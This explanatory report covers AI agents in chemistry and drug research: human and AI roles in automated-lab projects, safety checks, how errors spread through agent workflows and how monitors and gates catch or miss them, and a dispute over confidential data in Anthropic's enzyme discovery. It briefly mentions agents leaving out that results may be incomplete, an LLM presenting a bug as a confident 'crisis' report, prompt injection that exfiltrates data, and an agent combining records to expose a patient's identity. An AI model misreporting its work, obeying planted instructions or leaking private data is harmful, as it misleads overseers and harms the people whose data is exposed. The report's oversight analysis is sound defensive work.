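| Writing and ranking proposals | Produced and ranked thousands | Wrote the ranking criteria, read the shortlists and steered the next phase |
| Choosing what to test | Supplied the final shortlist | Picked four proposals |
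| Planning experiments | Turned the proposal into detailed laboratory instructions | Reviewed and corrected the plans |
| Running reactions | Ran 10,080 reactions and processed the data | Prepared reagents and supplies, and helped with basic operations |
| Planning the second screen | Interpreted the results and proposed follow-up tests | Reviewed the plans |
| Confirming the result | None reported | Repeated 14 pairs by hand |

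OpenAI calls the project "near-autonomous" rather than fully autonomous because chemists made important decisions throughout. The label suits the middle of the process, where the system designed, ran and analysed thousands of reactions with little help. It suits the beginning and end less well, because the few decisions people made there determined which reaction the system studied, which ideas reached the laboratory and whether anyone should believe the result.

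Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* goes further and says that the AI "picked the research area". But according to Jastrzębski, the team had set the goal of improving Chan–Lam coupling for large-scale manufacturing. The chemists also asked in their prompts whether a given strategy could improve a given type of reaction. GPT-5.4 therefore chose a problem within an area people had already chosen.

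GPT-5.4's ranking determined which ideas chemists never saw, because they read only the top of a list of thousands. The scoring models had much the same role for MAGI. Nobody has reported how good the rejected proposals were. Experiments supported three of the four proposals that chemists selected and disproved the other, which suggests that the top of the list was reasonable.

The last published plan also differs from the experiment that was run. That plan, in OpenAI's summary, pairs 50 boronic acids with 10 sulfonamides, for 500 pairs in all. It uses a mixture of water and the solvent DMSO, and mostly keeps copper at 1% or 2% of the amount of sulfonamide. It was meant to test whether air was a good enough oxidant when copper was scarce. The first screen didn't test this, because it never went below 10% copper. It also had only 96 pairs, used different solvents, and used five times the dose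 of TEMPO that GPT-5.4 had specified in the preceding draft.

OpenAI describes the human corrections as slight and names the removal of DMSO as the largest. Maria may have made the other changes when it turned the proposal into laboratory instructions, but this is unclear from the documents, which include a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning rather than the full trajectory. Establishing whether a person, GPT-5.4 or Maria chose the dose that worked would require the original logs.

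The preprint lists 22 human authors and does not mention GPT-5.4 or Maria. Naming people is right for accountability, since they can correct or withdraw the paper and a model can't. But according to the preprint, the researchers selected TEMPO as "a promising candidate", while in the model's summary it is a long shot. A chemist who reads only the preprint would misunderstand how the discovery was made.

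GPT-5.4's contribution is also hard to judge. The list had only ten oxidants, and a chemist with the same robots might have included TEMPO and found the same effect. But chemists had known about both TEMPO and the reaction since the 1990s and had not run this screen. A fair test would give a team of chemists the same goal, budget and laboratory without the model, and nobody has reported one.

Molecule.one has since repeated the approach with Google DeepMind, and the process was much faster. *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI*, a trade-press report, gives the time as 31 days and again uses the term "near-autonomously". The project started on 2 October 2026 with Google's Gemini 4 Argon model. According to *Искусственный интеллект ускоряет научные открытия*, a Ukrainian news report, people asked for a way to remove a nitrogen atom from a molecule and join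 two common fragments through a carbon–carbon bond. The system had a concept within three days. It later drafted a plan for 384 experiments in half an hour, and chemists checked and corrected the plan. Сизов (2026), in *Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті*, writes that the project would have failed without people, although the system saved them much of the work.

### Two other ways to divide the work

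OpenAI's earlier project with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that runs automated laboratories, gave the model more control over a narrower problem. The project aimed to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of broken-open cells instead of living ones. Researchers use it to produce small amounts of protein quickly, but the ingredients are expensive. The preprint *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a closed loop in which GPT-5 designed plates of reactions, Ginkgo's robots ran them, and the data went back to the model for the next round.

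Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 different mixtures on 580 plates. The test protein, a fluorescent one that is easy to measure, cost $698 per gram to make with the best published method. The laboratory cut this by 40%, to $422, and raised the amount of protein per litre by 27%. People prepared and loaded the materials and improved some of the laboratory procedures. Unlike the chemists at Molecule.one, they did not select each round's experiments from a shortlist.

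This was possible because the goal was a single number the laboratory could measure, and nearly every experiment was a new mixture of ingredients from a known list. The narrow goal also limits the result, since a mixture that works well for one fluorescent protein may not suit a protein a drug company wants to make.

Robin, a set of agents from the non-profit research organisation FutureHouse, reads the literature, proposes experiments and analyses the data, but people do all the laboratory work. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping the cells that support the retina to clear away debris, and proposed drugs that might do so. People tested ten of them on cultured cells, and Robin's analysis picked out one that blocks an enzyme called ROCK.

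Robin then proposed a follow-up experiment to see which genes the drug affected, and a further round of drugs to test. The best of these was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. The project took about two and a half months. Ripasudil had a promising effect in cells, but finding out whether it helps patients would take clinical trials.

Robin addressed the broadest question of the three projects but involved by far the fewest experiments. Testing ten drugs on cultured cells is an ordinary amount of work for a small team, and people can use whatever equipment a proposal needs. They can also notice things that a robot would miss, such as cells that look unhealthy before the test begins. A closed loop gives up that flexibility to run more experiments. It is most useful when the experiments are all alike and one measurement shows which is best,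 which isn't the case in much of drug research.

People can take part in Robin's work without supervising it. A scientist who follows an agent's proposal exactly provides labour, and supervises only if able and willing to refuse. By the same reasoning, a chemist can closely control a robotic laboratory by approving the list of materials and the limits within which the agent can combine them.

### What changes when the experiment is physical

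A bad prediction wastes computing time, but a bad experiment also uses up material. Even in the Maria Lab, which needs very little material, one boronic acid and two sulfonamides ran out after the first screen, and the team had to replace them in the second. All three compounds were available from a supplier, but nobody could reorder a patient's tissue sample. An allowance like the autonomy wallet could cover such materials too, and a person could approve any use of the last portion.

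Small volumes make this kind of research affordable. The first screen used each sulfonamide in 424 reactions, which together consumed less of it than a single reaction in the later tests by hand. Molecule.one's *Research Partnerships* gives the laboratory's capacity as 12,000 reactions a week, so at full speed both screens would have taken less than a week of the three-month project. If that figure is right, most of the time went on choosing, preparing and checking the experiments. Neither company has published the project's cost, which makes it difficult to compare the project with a conventional one.

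Equipment also limits what an agent can sensibly propose. A robot adds most ingredients as solutions, so GPT-5.4's plans include detailed calculations of how much solvent each ingredient would add. In some designs, the ingredients brought in so much DMSO that the mixture no longer matched its description. An agent that ignored this could attribute an effect of the DMSO to a new solvent. In the Ginkgo project, software checked that the robots could physically carry out each design before they ran it.

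Experiments are harder to reproduce than calculations. Conditions in a tiny well differ from those in a flask, so a result may not hold at a larger scale. The tests by hand matter for this reason, but they were not independent, because the two companies that ran the project also reported them. The supporting information for *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings* gives the full recipes but omits the method for turning instrument readings into yields, which is marked confidential.

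That omission matters little for judging whether TEMPO helps a particular pair, because a chemist compares two readings of the same product and any error in the conversion affects both equally. But the mean yields and the 30% threshold depend on the conversion, so outsiders can't fully check the headline figures. They can still repeat the reactions with ordinary glassware and measure the yields their own way, which makes the results much easier to trust than if only a specialised robotic laboratory could reproduce them.

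### Who checks that an experiment is safe and lawful

OpenAI says that chemists in the Molecule.one project selected the proposals, reviewed the experimental plans and kept control of the physical equipment. The companies had also chosen a well-known reaction for making drug-like molecules and excluded work on toxins and chemical weapons. GPT-5.4 had been through evaluations with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and OpenAI had designed the system to refuse harmful requests.

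The removal of DMSO shows why a laboratory needs a chemist's review as well as a model that refuses harmful requests. Chemists were concerned that DMSO could react with the stronger oxidants in the comparison. GPT-5.4 had dropped hydrogen peroxide from one draft, partly because the peroxide could oxidise DMSO and make the results vary. But it treated this as a data-quality problem and kept DMSO alongside other strong oxidants. The request contained no malicious intent for a filter to detect.

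Laboratories therefore need several checks, because each looks for something different:

- **The purpose.** The model's developer can train it to refuse requests for weapons or other clearly harmful work, and the laboratory can decline projects that it does not understand.
- **The materials and products.** Staff or software can compare the ingredients and expected products with official lists of controlled drugs, chemical weapons and other restricted substances. Many suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders for sequences from dangerous organisms.
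- **The procedure.** A chemist or biologist has to judge whether the combination, quantity and temperature are safe on the equipment available, and what to do with the waste.
- **Permission.** Some work needs a licence or the approval of a committee, including many experiments with animals, human samples or genetically modified organisms.

Lists are the easiest of these checks to automate, but drug research often aims to make new molecules, which won't be listed by name. Some laws do cover whole families of related structures. Toxicity models, like MAGI's scoring models, may be unreliable for unfamiliar molecules, so a qualified person should decide whether to make an unknown compound, even if the software finds no problem.

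The agent can't hold a licence or answer to a safety inspector. Those duties stay with the organisation that runs the laboratory and the people it appoints, even if a customer's agent designed the experiment. This could be difficult in a remote laboratory that serves many customers, because its staff may see a list of liquids to mix without knowing what the customer wants to make. They need enough information about the purpose and expected product to review the experiment themselves, and the right to refuse it if they don't get that information.

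No chemist could usefully examine 5,088 reactions one by one, but a screen of that size requires far fewer judgements because it reuses the same ingredients. The first screen combined 20 starting materials with ten oxidants and a handful of solvents, bases and copper levels. A chemist can review those ingredients, look for dangerous combinations and set limits on quantity and temperature. Software can then block anything outside the limits and let the agent vary the mixtures within them. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) calls its own system for automated laboratories an "authorization-bounded agent". The limits have to cover new ingredients as well as larger amounts, since one unreviewed addition could make a hazardous mixture in every well of a plate.

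## How one wrong answer spreads through a research workflow

On 30 September 2026, PharmaVoice and BioPharma Dive reported a case in which an AI chemistry agent asked whether a molecule had a known hepatobiliary (liver or bile duct) side effect. The agent made a small mistake and carried on. In *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake*, Mukherjee (2026) uses the case to ask what happens when the next decision is based on a wrong answer.

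Suppose an agent searches a side-effect database under a compound's old name, finds no entry and records that the compound has no known effects on the liver. It may then leave a liver test out of the plan and rank the compound above safer ones. Both decisions would be reasonable if the recorded answer were true, so a chemist who reviews only those decisions might not notice the error.

One safeguard is to make the agent stop when it finds no evidence, as the agent in *A Precedent-Guided Co-Scientist for Side-Effect-Aware Drug Redesign* (2026) does. Its developers gave it the antihistamine terfenadine and the side effect QT prolongation, a disturbance of the heart's rhythm. Neither of the agent's two side-effect databases covered the link, so it halted for human review instead of proposing new structures. Terfenadine left the market in the 1990s because of this effect, so treating the gap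 in the databases as evidence of safety would have been a serious mistake.

### The arithmetic of a long chain

If each of $n$ steps is right with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, the whole chain is right with probability $p^n$. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right sounds reliable, but over 20 steps:

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

If an AI agent has a 95% chance of getting each step right, and errors are independent, only about 36% of its 20-step runs would be free of errors. To get 95% of those runs right, it would have to be right about 99.7% of the time at each step.

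Checking each step helps a great deal. If a check catches and corrects 80% of errors, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the probability that all 20 steps are right is $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%. This assumes that the check never makes a correct step wrong.

Errors at different steps are not independent. They tend to cluster because some questions are harder than others, and this can make the outcome better than the formula predicts. Suppose an agent gets every step right on half of its projects and 90% of steps right on the other half. Its average is still 95%, but about 56% of its 20-step runs are free of errors (all of the easy ones and 12% of the hard ones). Some errors are also harmless, and later steps may correct others.

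The outcome can also be worse. The formula assumes step 20 is as reliable as step 1, although by then the agent has much more text to keep track of. The 82% figure is also too high if the check shares the agent's weaknesses. If most errors come from gaps in one database, and the check consults the same database, it will catch few of them and the result will be close to 36% again.

### What happens after an error

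The formula gives the chance that a run contains an error, but not how much damage the error does. To measure the damage, *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) inserted errors into agents' tool calls. Each task ran twice with the same model, using simulated tools such as a weather service, a calendar and medical records. In one run, software intercepted the agent's first tool call and replaced one detail with a plausible wrong one, such as Manchester instead of London, another patient's number or a related drug. The agent then received the result of the altered call, and could still notice that it didn't match the request.

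Across 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, planting an error in one run of each pair raised the rate of wrong final answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. The increase was 44.7 percentage points in pairs where the tools accepted every call in the run with the error. In many of the other pairs, the error had little chance to spread, and two of the models showed no effect because they rarely made a valid tool call.

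Most of the models were small or older, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, and over half of their unaltered runs failed, partly because the prompt didn't explain what inputs the tools expected. Current agents would fail less often, but the effect of a planted error on them is harder to predict. A better model makes more valid calls, which lets more wrong inputs through, but it may also be better at spotting a strange result. Planting errors also doesn't show how often they occur naturally. *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) plants errors too, because capable models rarely picked the wrong item on its tasks otherwise.

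Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, measured how errors build up as tasks get longer. Each tool in their tests turned one number into another, and the model had to choose the next tool based on whether the number was odd or even. They scored the steps first when they gave the model a correct history, and then when it continued from its own earlier results. The table shows the share of steps that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, got right.

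| Steps in the task | With a correct history | With its own history |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 69.2% | 59.2% |
| 4 | 60.0% | 36.5% |
| 6 | 57.2% | 17.9% |
| 8 | 54.3% | 17.4% |

In six-step tasks, the model's own earlier mistakes made it lose 69% of the accuracy it had with a correct history. ALLaM 2 7B, the other small model, lost 68%. Larger models did far better, and Qwen3.6 27B made no mistakes in 298 steps. Llama 3.3 70B showed no apparent loss of accuracy in four-step tasks, but six of its seven mistakes there came at the last step, so they couldn't affect later steps. In six-step tasks it lost 19%, though it attempted only 12 of them.

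Most of the small models' drop in accuracy after an earlier mistake came from working correctly with wrong inputs. The tools' formulas were hidden, so a model with a wrong number could not recover the right one, even if it followed the rule correctly. Noorain and colleagues rescored the steps by whether the model used the number it had correctly. On this measure, an earlier mistake reduced accuracy by only about 15% for Llama 3.1 8B and 32% for ALLaM, though both estimates are imprecise. A drug-research agent could fail in the same way by correctly analyzing the wrong compound.

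Agents in real projects often have information that could expose a mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined how well agents use it. They had an LLM annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems on general tasks, such as answering questions by searching the web. The original fault typically entered about 18% of the way through a run, and the visible failure came much later. In 72% of runs, the agents had produced or received evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it.

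The sample includes only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents notice their mistakes and recover. The figures do suggest that giving an agent more information is not enough if nothing makes it compare new results with its existing conclusions.

Early mistakes also seem common in scientific work. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) is a collection of runs by AI research agents. In 68% of the 116 runs that contained at least one error, the first error came at the first tool call, partly because the test's design usually made a tool call the first substantial action. A wrong compound or protein at that point still affects everything that follows, so a company with time for only one check should probably make it early.

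### Errors that look like good results

A plausible wrong number is harder to detect than a crash. *Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models on 1,078 chemistry tasks, from designing molecules and planning their synthesis to interpreting measurements. The agents could use 75 specialised tools, and programs graded their answers against published references or the requirements of the task. The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.545 out of 1. The test didn't include Claude or the strongest models from OpenAI and Google, so the best current agents may score higher.

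Agents often submitted chemically invalid results after running their tools successfully. Liu and colleagues give the example of calculating a molecule's energy, where the user has to specify the molecule's spin state, which depends on how many electrons are unpaired. With the wrong spin state, the program may still finish normally and return a believable energy. Similarly, a synthesis plan can be in the right format but squeeze several reactions into one step.

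Scores also varied with the type of work. Synthesis planning and choosing successive experiments were the hardest areas, and the model that was best at choosing experiments ranked only twelfth overall. A company therefore can't use one reliability figure for an agent as $p$ for every step of a project.

The error may already be in the data the agent uses. While preparing their tasks, Liu and colleagues found that thousands of entries in a database of chemical reactions labelled palladium, a metal used as a catalyst, as a solvent. An agent that copied such an entry would propose an impossible recipe.

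Information can also disappear between a database and the agent. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) examined 15 scientific resources available through ToolUniverse, a platform that connects agents to research tools. The researchers confirmed 91 silent failures, in which a tool call appeared to succeed but the information was incomplete or altered, with no warning to the agent or user. They had looked for likely faults, so the number doesn't show how often ordinary queries fail.

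Most of these failures arose in the software between the agent and the data, and few came from an agent misreading a good result. For example, the website of AMPSphere, a database of antimicrobial peptides, gives the probability that a peptide will destroy red blood cells, but the version of the database for other software omits it. An agent could query AMPSphere correctly, find no sign of this danger and recommend a harmful peptide. Singh and colleagues observed that the agent usually reported obvious failures, such as an unavailable service, but often did not mention that results might be incomplete.

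Such errors can also be missing from a company's own statistics. In the MAGI study, Llompart and colleagues counted an operational error only when a tool interaction visibly failed or was invalid. This is a sensible way to measure recovery from technical faults, but a project with few recorded errors could still contain many silent ones.

A language model later in the chain may make the error harder to recognise. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an agent system in which a text-encoding bug caused error codes to appear in material that an LLM was supposed to analyse. The LLM was told to look for patterns and wrote a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The system sent this to the user as a routine report. Anyone who saw the original codes would have suspected a bug, but the report contained no such clue.

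### Checks between steps: DrugCoding and Mozi

One remedy is to have ordinary software check each result before the next step can use it. *DrugCoding* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent system that does this for computational drug discovery. When a scientific model returns a result, a program checks that it has the right structure, belongs to the right molecule or protein and came from the model the system had selected. The agents also pass molecules and files by reference instead of typing them out again, which should prevent errors like the shortened molecular structures in AstraZeneca's ChatInvent.

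On a benchmark of tool use in drug discovery, DrugCoding completed an average of 97.35% of sessions correctly on the first attempt across seven language models. The best alternative, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, completed 88.11%. The difference matters more in a long project. If a project needed 20 such sessions and the outcome of each was independent of the others, DrugCoding would complete about 58% of projects without an error, and Codex about 8%.

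The benchmark is less informative about difficult work. On the 10% of tasks that Hu and colleagues call the most challenging, DrugCoding's lead fell to 1.3 points because the best alternative scored about 96.6%, well above any alternative's average on the full set. Either the difficulty ranking is poor or it measures something other than the difficulty of calling tools. A correct call doesn't guarantee a correct prediction, since a scoring model can be used outside its range. An LLM also writes DrugCoding's report from the checked results, and no other model reviews the text, so the report could still introduce an error.

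*Mozi* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, March 2026) proposes more extensive controls. The system divides the work into stages, from choosing a target to improving a promising compound. Each stage follows a set workflow, and its output must pass a quality check before the next stage begins. For example, software must prepare a protein's structure properly before docking, which calculates how a molecule fits into the protein. When a decision is highly uncertain, the system stops so that a person can review the work.

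In Mozi, a supervisor agent makes the plan and delegates tasks to other agents. It has a fixed budget of steps, and after each one it decides whether it has enough information, should continue or needs a new plan. Mozi also applies the principle of least privilege by restricting tools by role. In the production setting, an agent that searches the literature doesn't have the docking tool on its list, so it can't start a compute-intensive docking calculation by mistake.

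Many proteins exist in several forms, called isoforms. Cao and colleagues illustrate the problem they want to solve with an agent that may select an isoform unrelated to the disease. The next stage could then spend hours of computing time finding molecules that fit the wrong isoform. A gate that checks whether the structure is complete and ready for docking would miss this mistake, because the wrong isoform can have a good structure. To catch it, the gate would have to compare the isoform with evidence about the disease, which is much harder to automate.

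The evidence for Mozi comes from a benchmark of biomedical tasks, where it coordinated tools more accurately than existing systems, and case studies, where it proposed drug candidates that performed well in computer predictions. This evidence can't support Cao and colleagues' strong claim that Mozi's safeguards "completely mitigate error accumulation". A direct test would plant errors at each stage, as Gurram did, and count how many passed the gates with and without human review.

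### What gates cost and what they miss

A review step can fail by letting an error through or by stopping good work. *ChemTriage* (2026) measured both kinds of failure in AI systems that review chemical synthesis plans before anyone carries them out. The ChemTriage system approved one of 33 plans with a confirmed conflict and wrongly rejected none of the other 67. A competing method, ChemConsensus, approved five of 29 faulty plans and wrongly rejected 17 of 57 others. It returned no decision on another 16 of its 102 requests, mainly because of technical failures during its several rounds of model calls.

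Even ChemTriage made the wrong decision on 29 of 100 plans. Very few of these mistakes were wrongful rejections or approvals of faulty plans, so the rest probably involved plans with too little information for a clear answer. Those mistakes are less dangerous than approving a faulty plan, but they can still waste a chemist's time.

False alarms add up the same way errors do. If a gate follows every step and wrongly stops 5% of correct steps, it will interrupt 64% of flawless 20-step runs. With gates only at the ends of four stages, as in a system like Mozi, this falls to about 19%, but an error can then affect every remaining step in its stage before a gate checks it. A reasonable compromise is to put gates where the next step is expensive or hard to undo, and to use cheap automatic checks elsewhere.

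A gate can also appear to work because it stops a lot of runs. Gurram tested a monitor that withheld an answer when a run looked suspicious. The monitor reduced wrong answers, but no more than withholding the same number of answers at random would have. A company should compare a gate with random stops before paying for it.

An LLM used as the gate can miss errors. When Gurram's programs scored the answers, the planted errors raised the failure rate by 22 percentage points. When three LLMs judged the same answers, the increase was only 2.5 points. The LLMs compared each answer with a task description that didn't contain the correct value. A reviewer needs access to the original evidence, or it can judge only whether an answer looks reasonable.

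Errors of scientific judgement are among the hardest to catch. *TxBench-PP* (2026), which covers preclinical pharmacology, examined 1,834 failed runs. Of the failures with an identifiable scientific error, 71% involved the wrong method or a badly chosen cut-off. In one task, an agent analysed a gene-editing experiment to find the genes that cells need to survive. It did not exclude editing guides that matched several places in the genome, so the list filled up with genes that only seemed essential. The list would have passed a check on names and formats because every entry was a real gene with a real score.

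Average accuracy can also hide changes in which answers are wrong. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026) compared a prediction tool in an altered state with the same tool running normally. In a screen of 1,024 human cells, the alteration created one false positive and corrected another error, so the total number of errors stayed the same. The study also had an agent decide which of 2,009 compounds to test for a heart risk and which to advance without testing. There, a new error could send a dangerous compound forward even if a correction elsewhere kept the total the same. Checking whole trajectories can help, and VITAL, a method for deciding how much evidence an agent needs, does this.

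Finally, catching an error doesn't undo its effects. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of cases, but no response removed the original error. Returning the agent to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. In the example of the compound with an old name, correcting the database search would not put the liver test back into the plan. The system would also have to find the decisions that relied on the wrong answer and reconsider them.

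## Confidential research data and the dispute over a CRISPR-like enzyme

Confidential data can pass through an agent's work unnoticed, just as errors can. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that agents running its model Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses. A biologist who had used Claude for years replied that his team already knew about the system and had shared its unpublished work with the model. Nobody has shown that any information passed from his team to Anthropic's, and an outsider would find it very hard to prove or rule out. A drug company faces the same difficulty whenever it lets a supplier's agent work on the company's research.

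### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) introduced a new biology laboratory and its first result, an enzyme system found in bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. Its gene sits next to a partner gene and an array of repeated DNA. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. The array resembles the one in CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene editing, but ART lacks the cas genes found near CRISPR arrays.

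Constantin (2026) describes the search in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. Anthropic's scientists gave Claude Mythos 5 a single brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and the agents opened further tasks as they went. The search took 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, which headlines reported as "950 agents". The agents collected about 200,000 reverse transcriptase clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read.

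ART came from a side investigation. An agent was looking through the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme and noted that a repeating pattern was visible "by eye". Before reporting the pattern, it counted the copies, checked the literature and looked for similar arrays in known systems.

Anthropic says its scientists gave "only high-level direction", but other statements make their part sound larger. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), a blog post that collects the competing accounts, quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude". It also points out that Anthropic's technical report divides the work into two phases. The agents first searched without human intervention, and then the scientists directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. People had also chosen the enzyme family to search,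 and they did all the laboratory work.

Anthropic does not know what ART does. Its scientists found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs, but they have not shown that the enzyme is active. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at MIT who reviewed the work, called it "genuinely intriguing". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes a biologist's viral post arguing that spotting an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery lies in working out what the cluster does. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post.

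### The two accounts

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told The New York Times that he first came across the enzymes in 2022 in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes. His team nicknamed the enzymes "jumbotrons". He said the team had known about the repeats for more than a year. It had not published the work, but it regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, sharing unpublished information with it. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* reports that the team had used Anthropic's models in its research for three years.

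The CNN report *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) quotes Mestre as saying that ART was "essentially the same finding" as the Copenhagen work. He did not allege deliberate copying. He worried that Anthropic might have used his team's information to train later models, but he thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. He decided to stop using Claude and recommended that others look for alternatives, according to *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* (Martínez Ron, 2026).

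The New York Times report, which The Irish Times ran as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), included Anthropic's reply. The company said that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. The first claim is compatible with Mestre's account, because his team had not published. The other two, if true, rule out the most direct ways his conversations could have led to the discovery.

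The overlap alone is weak evidence of a leak, because the sequences were already in databases and two groups looking at the same DNA can notice the same repeats. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times, "Many of us know about these systems." Knowledge that circulates informally in the field could also have influenced the choice of enzyme family without anyone reading a transcript. That would fit Mestre's preferred explanation, though nobody has produced evidence for it.

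Anthropic's best evidence that Claude made the discovery independently is the company's own transcripts. In the technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues write that Claude recognised the repeats by examining the DNA directly, and trace this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. So Claude could have noticed the array without having read about it. But a model that had seen a description of the system in training might be more likely to look beside that enzyme, and its transcript would not necessarily show why.

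Three checks would narrow this down:

- **Dates.** If the Copenhagen team first mentioned the repeats to Claude after Anthropic had finished collecting Mythos 5's training data, training can't explain the match. The team can date its own conversations, and Anthropic knows when it stopped collecting.
- **A repeat search.** Anthropic could run the same brief several times with a model trained before the team shared its work. If that model also found ART, a leak would be unnecessary to explain the discovery. A failure would mean less, since an older model may simply be worse at the task.
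- **An outside examiner.** Someone bound by confidentiality could search the training data for passages from the Copenhagen drafts and inspect the records of who opened which transcripts.

The last check matters because, according to Anthropic's announcement, the same team trains Claude in biology and runs the laboratory's experiments. Confidentiality therefore depends heavily on the barrier between that team and users' conversations, and only Anthropic can currently check whether that barrier works.

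### Where confidential data can go

Suppose a drug company's chemist asks an agent why a new series of compounds damages liver cells. To find relevant pages in the electronic laboratory notebook, the agent may search a retrieval index, which stores copied passages along with numerical codes for their meaning. It then reads the pages into its working context, the text that the model can process at one time. The copies in the index can outlast the originals and may lack their access restrictions.

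Next, the agent looks for similar molecules in outside databases. Anthropic advertises more than 60 scientific databases for its Claude Science workbench, so a single question might reach many places. Even a search with no results can reveal an unpublished compound, because the query contains its structure. The system then logs the exchange. The supplier's staff might read part of the log while investigating a fault or suspected misuse, and the supplier might later use it to train a model.

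| Route | Main control | What the customer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Working context | Provide only the records the task needs, and start a new session for each project | Its own record of what the agent read |
| Retrieval index | Apply the user's access rights to every search, and delete copies along with their originals | Whether test accounts can find records they shouldn't |
| Outside tools | Allow only approved services, and keep local copies of public databases | Its own network records of outgoing requests |
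| Logs | Set a short retention limit at the supplier | The contract and its own settings, but not the supplier's backups |
| Supplier's staff | Restrict access by contract and keep customer data in a separate environment | Access records and auditors' reports, if the supplier provides them |
| Later training | Forbid it by contract, or run the model where the supplier receives no data | Very little directly |

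The customer can largely control the first three routes. The most common mistake there is to run the agent under a service account that can read everything and trust it to show each user only what that user may see. It is safer for the agent to inherit the user's access rights, because the database then refuses forbidden requests regardless of the model's output. Inherited rights can also let an agent alter systems, so they should be read-only where possible. Instructions hidden in a document can make an agent send data out, which is another reason to limit what the agent can read and where it can send data.

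A company can also close the last three routes by running a model on its own servers, provided that nothing on those servers sends data back to the supplier. Products that run only partly on the customer's machines need closer checking. Anthropic's *Claude Science (beta)* describes connections to a laboratory's notebooks and internal systems, with full analyses running on the customer's own infrastructure. A large sequencing file can therefore stay where it is, but any passage or result that Claude reads must still reach the computers that run Claude.

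Retention limits are useful because nobody can leak or train on a log that no longer exists. But they can fail for reasons outside the contract. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. According to OpenAI, the order did not cover its enterprise customers or those with an agreement that it would store nothing. Storing nothing was the strongest protection because it left no copy to preserve.

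The type of account also affects whether Anthropic can train on a user's chats. When Anthropic revised its consumer terms in August 2025, it let people with personal accounts choose whether it could train on their chats, and said it would keep the chats for up to five years if they agreed. The change did not apply to business accounts. A scientist who pastes a draft into a personal account may therefore be working under quite different terms from a colleague using the company's account. Anthropic's statement about ART goes further than those terms by ruling out training on any user transcripts. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data to check these commitments.

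Auditors can test whether a supplier restricts access and deletes logs on schedule, though a general audit won't trace what happened to one particular finding. A customer can also plant a distinctive false detail in its documents, such as an invented compound name, and ask later models about it. If a model reproduces the name, the data has leaked somewhere, but a negative result reveals little because models fail to reproduce most of what they train on.

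A ban on training is also too narrow when the supplier does its own research, because one of its scientists could learn a customer's drug target simply by reading a log. R&D World reports that Anthropic runs a drug programme while selling Claude Science to drug companies, and that Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who wrote the ART report with five others, did not say what Anthropic would do with promising candidates. The contract should therefore forbid any use of customer data in the supplier's own research and keep the supplier's research staff away from that data.

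### Records that are safe only apart

Access rights normally apply to one record at a time. An agent can obey all of them and still reveal something its user should not know, by combining records that the user is allowed to read separately but not together.

In a hypothetical trial, 600 patients make their first visits evenly over 300 working days, so an average of two share each date. A researcher can see each patient's test results under a code number, with the patient's sex and first-visit date. For another part of the job, the researcher can also see the clinic's appointment list, which gives names. The researcher could use the dates to match the two lists, and sex would often distinguish patients who share a date. A person would have to do this deliberately, and would probably know it was forbidden. An agent with the same access, asked why patient 417 had an abnormal liver result, might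 match the lists to find more background and include the patient's name in its answer.

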